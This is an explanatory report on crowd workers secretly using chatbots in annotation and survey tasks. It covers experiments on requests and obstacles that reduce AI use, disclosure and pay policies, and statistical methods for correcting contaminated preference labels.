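On 3 July 2023, the researchers asked more than 160 workers to summarise medical abstracts and did not mention AI. Using a classifier, they estimated AI use at 33% to 35%, depending on how they converted its scores into a rate. On 23 July, they gave the same task to 720 workers, paid £10 an hour, and randomly divided them into nine groups. Some workers received no request about AI. Others were asked indirectly, through an instruction to write "in your own words". The rest were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring them. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some groups, either by showing the abstract as an image or by blocking copying and pasting.

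The table shows the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut AI use by almost half. With about 80 workers in each group, the true reduction could be from about 4 to 20 percentage points. Averaged across the table, each obstacle lowered estimated AI use by 7 or 8 points, the direct request by 6, and the indirect request by 2, which was not statistically significant. The obstacles probably worked by making AI less convenient. Workers who admitted using it finished 22% faster overall, but the researchers found no significant time saving in the groups that faced an obstacle.

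The direct request may have reduced admissions of AI use more than AI use itself. When no obstacle was in place, the request cut the share of workers who admitted using AI from 16% to 3%, but the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 28% to 24%. Xu and Malkin found that blocking pasting has a similar drawback, because it removes one of the best signs of AI use.

The direct request also reduced the share of essential keywords that workers kept, a measure of summary quality, by about 6%, even among summaries that the classifier labelled human. The researchers suspect that workers who were told not to use AI became reluctant to reuse the abstract's phrases. Summaries that reuse phrases score higher on this measure, so the summaries may not have been worse in other ways. None of the methods for preventing AI use made the summaries significantly more varied.

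These results are more than three years old. ChatGPT became able to read images while the researchers were writing their article, so showing text as an image now does little to prevent AI use, and it shuts out people who use screen readers. Some browser agents can fill in a form without pasting. The experiment is still good evidence that workers respond to a clear request and to inconvenience, but a requester shouldn't expect the same measures to halve AI use today.

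### Clear rules and safe disclosure

A written rule against AI use is easy to add. Rilla and colleagues suggest telling participants why the study needs their own thoughts, prohibiting AI tools, and inviting them to ask the researchers, not a chatbot, about anything unclear. Participants then confirm that they agree. Such a statement might make AI use sound common and discourage honest people. In the 2023 experiment, workers who knew about research on AI use were not significantly more likely to use it, which is slight evidence against this worry. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, Buschmann (2026) registered a trial that compares allowing AI, forbidding it and not mentioning it among about 450 respondents. The registry lists no results yet.

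Partial permission is harder to get right than a ban. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected AI policies from clients who hire freelancers and asked 100 freelancers what each policy allowed. When clients permitted AI only for minor tasks, freelancers thought they could do more with it than the clients intended. For example, many freelancers considered generating ideas a minor task, while clients considered it major. When clients encouraged AI use, freelancers underestimated how much they were allowed to do with it.

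Hwang and colleagues recommend giving examples of both permitted and forbidden uses. A rule for preference labels might allow a worker to use a chatbot to translate a reply or correct their own grammar, but not to compare the replies, suggest a grade or draft the reason. The study measured how people interpret rules, not whether they follow them. Many violations occurred under ICML's ban even though the rule was clear.

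Requesters also need to ask about AI use, because few people volunteer it. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, of whom 16 disclosed AI use only when asked and five disclosed it routinely. Freelancers were least willing to disclose under a ban, since an admission would confirm they had broken it. Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder", in which minor help needs no report, larger contributions need a short description, and full automation needs advance approval.

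Promising not to punish people gets only some of them to admit using AI. After the 2023 task, the researchers told workers that admitting AI use would not affect their pay or accounts. Of 31 workers who showed strong signs of using AI, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting blank lines that ChatGPT's interface adds, only 11 admitted it. Some of the 31 had just read that the researchers would be monitoring AI use, which may have made the promise less believable.

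Disclosure can also protect workers. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) points out that a statement made in advance can serve as evidence if a detector wrongly flags someone's work. It warns that people who disclose using AI for translation may face bias because they reveal that they are not native English speakers. A requester can reduce that risk by hiding disclosures from whoever grades the work.

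If the requester needs only an overall rate, workers can answer without revealing their own AI use. *Directional Gaussian hypergeometric beta distributions and their uses in contaminated binary sampling* (2025) describes surveys that use a die to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Suppose each worker rolls a die in private, answers truthfully about AI use on a 1 or 2, and says "yes" on any other number. If 30% used AI, about 77% will say "yes", and the requester can recover the rate as 3 × 0.767 − 2 = 0.30. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 500 workers, its standard error is 5.7 points instead of 2. Workers who distrust the method can still ignore the die and say "no".

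### Pay, task design and supervision

Higher pay is expensive, and there is little evidence on whether it reduces AI use. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial that should provide more evidence. They planned to recruit about 3,000 Prolific participants for tasks including summarising and data labelling, and to independently vary base pay, bonuses, technical obstacles and penalties for AI use. The trial runs until 31 December 2026 and has no published results.

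The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. A bonus for accuracy rewards effort, but it also gives workers a reason to consult a chatbot if they think it will answer better than they would. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) argues that money alone can backfire by making people care only about finishing. It cites an experiment in which children who liked drawing drew less in their free time after receiving a promised reward. This is weak evidence about annotators, because most of them would never have compared chatbot replies for enjoyment in the first place.

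Santy and colleagues also blame splitting work into tiny, repetitive pieces. This complicates the common advice to keep tasks short, because 500 short tasks may bore a worker more than ten long ones. One freelancer told Hwang and colleagues that a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks within days was "a clear green light for AI". A requester could instead limit how many comparisons each person does in a day. No experiment appears to have tested this. Xu and Malkin compared a five-minute survey with a ten-minute one, but their results were inconclusive.

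Vetting workers by their past ratings does not seem to be enough. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with approval rates above 98%, but still flagged 84% of one Mechanical Turk group. Some researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey prefer a small in-house team whose work they check at random. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest restricting tasks to phones, which make copying between windows more awkward. However, phones increasingly have AI assistants built in and are poorly suited to comparing two long replies.

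Direct supervision gives the strongest protection, because an observer can see whether someone opens a chatbot. It is too expensive for most large datasets, and a small group of supervised people may not represent the population whose preferences the requester wants. Supervision makes more sense for test sets and for samples used to measure error rates.

### Supplying an AI tool openly

A requester who expects workers to use AI anyway can provide a chatbot on the task page and log every question and answer. The log shows which model people used, which tasks they asked about and whether they changed their minds, but not what they asked another chatbot on their phone.

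Giving annotators an AI tool may not save time. In the main experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each question, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Their labels moved sharply towards GPT-4's. Providing the tool openly lets researchers measure this influence, but telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent it.

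A requester can preserve a worker's unaided judgement by recording it before making the AI tool available, as PrivacyAlign does. The requester can also switch the tool on for a random half of the tasks and compare the labels. Requesters should keep unaided choices separate from revised ones, especially in a test set, where AI-influenced labels would inflate a model's score.

### Deleting, weighting or relabelling

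Deleting all data from flagged workers can replace one bias with another, because honest workers whose taste resembles a model's are more likely to be flagged.

Suppose 1,000 workers each label the same number of comparisons between chatbots A and B. Of these, 300 copy their labels from a model that chooses A 80% of the time. Half of the 700 honest workers also choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, for an average of 60%. A check flags all 300 copiers and 140 of the honest workers who choose A 80% of the time.

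| Labels used | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 workers | 66% |
| The 560 unflagged workers | 55% |
| The 700 honest workers | 60% |

The original data overstated people's preference for A by 6 points, and the cleaned data understate it by 5. A stricter check that also removed the remaining honest workers who prefer A would lower A's share to 40%, a larger error than leaving the data uncleaned.

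In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users differed from other respondents on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. For example, they were more likely to say that they had operated a drone and less likely to support strict data policies. Deleting their responses would change the findings, but nobody can tell how much of the change would come from removing false answers rather than people with different views.

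Weighting is gentler. Each flagged label counts in proportion to the chance that an honest worker produced it, which is 140/440, or 0.32, in the example. The weighted share choosing A is then

(560 × 0.55 + 0.32 × 440 × 0.80) / (560 + 0.32 × 440) = 60%

When training a reward model, the requester multiplies each label's loss by the same weight. The result is exact here only because copiers and flagged honest workers choose A equally often. The two groups may choose A on different comparisons, so copied labels can still make a reward model score individual replies incorrectly. The requester also needs the check's error rates to calculate the weight.

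Relabelling a random sample under supervision costs more but requires fewer assumptions. Collecting one supervised label for each of 400 comparisons estimates the preference for A with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The requester doesn't need to know who used AI, how many did or which model they copied. If the supervised workers are chosen at random from the original workforce, the sample also includes the views of people who would otherwise have used a chatbot. Four hundred labels are too few to train a reward model, but the requester can use them to test whether deleting or weighting suspicious labels makes a reward model better at predicting people's choices.

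The sample has to be random. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why for a similar problem, in which people label a small sample to measure a model's grading errors. Suppose 66% of the original labels are A, and in a random sample, supervised workers choose A on 73% of the comparisons originally labelled A and 35% of those labelled B. The estimated share of A in the whole dataset is then 0.66 × 0.73 + 0.34 × 0.35 = 60%. If the requester had instead picked comparisons so that supervised workers chose A and B equally often, the two figures would have been 64% and 27%, and the estimate would have been 51%, even though the original labels' error rates were the same.

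### Correcting a total and reporting bounds

A requester who can't relabel anything can still correct an overall result. Suppose workers choose A on 66% of comparisons, a model chooses A on 80% of the same comparisons, and 30% of the workers' labels are copies of the model's. Then

people's preference = (observed share − contamination rate × model's share) / (1 − contamination rate)

which is (0.66 − 0.30 × 0.80) / 0.70 = 60%.

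The contamination rate is usually uncertain, so the requester should repeat the calculation over a plausible range. The last two columns below show what happens without two further assumptions.

| Contamination rate | People's preference for A | Range if the model's choices are unknown | Range for all workers if AI users' own views are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% | 57.5% to 82.5% | 50% to 70% |
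| 30% | 60% | 51% to 94% | 42% to 72% |
| 40% | 56.7% | 43% to 100% | 34% to 74% |

The third column allows for any model, from one that always chooses A to one that never does. Even then, a majority of honest workers prefer A as long as the contamination rate is below 32%. If the requester knows roughly which model workers copied, the estimate varies much less. At 30% contamination, a model that chose A on 85% of comparisons instead of 80% would lower the estimate from 60% to 58%.

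The 60% describes only the labels that people produced themselves. Extending it to the whole workforce assumes that AI users would have answered like the others, which may be false. In the 2023 experiment, younger workers were more likely to use AI, so if preferences vary with age, the corrected figure would underrepresent those of younger workers.

The last column drops this assumption and uses a method that the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski published in 1995. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies it to the difference between two treatments in a trial where some yes-or-no outcomes are unusable. For a single share, such as the preference for A, the lower bound counts none of the unusable answers towards A and the upper bound counts all of them. Here, honest labels for A make up 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the total. The true share is 42%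 if all the AI users would have chosen B, and 72% if they would all have chosen A. Because this range includes 50%, it doesn't show which chatbot people prefer, but reporting it shows how much the 60% depends on the assumption.

None of these ranges includes sampling error, which the correction increases. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error is 1.5 points for the observed 66% and 2.1 points for the corrected 60% even if the contamination rate is known exactly.

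### What to document

Later users can't repeat these calculations unless the dataset's publisher keeps the suspicious answers. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 25 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers excluded them, while 12 kept them with a label. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) presents a collection of people's descriptions of themselves. Two of the answers obviously came from a chatbot and others look suspicious, but the dataset includes them all so that researchers can apply their own criteria. Keeping every answer suits a research archive better than training data, for which a publisher can provide a filtered version alongside the original.

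A dataset's documentation should include:

- the exact rule on AI use, with its examples, and whether it changed during collection
- the collection dates, platform, pay, permitted devices and any vetting or supervision
- any AI tool that the requester supplied, its version, and which labels workers made or revised after using it
- the checks that the requester ran, their thresholds, and their error rates on honest workers and on AI answers
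- how many workers and labels each check flagged, and what the requester did with them
- the estimated contamination rate, with a range and the method behind it
- the main results before and after any deletion, weighting or correction
- the size of any supervised sample, and how the requester chose its tasks and workers

The publisher can attach a flag to each suspicious label without revealing who wrote it. Worker codes should not match platform accounts, because another requester might refuse someone work because of an unproven flag. The publisher can withhold hidden phrases and exact thresholds until collection ends.
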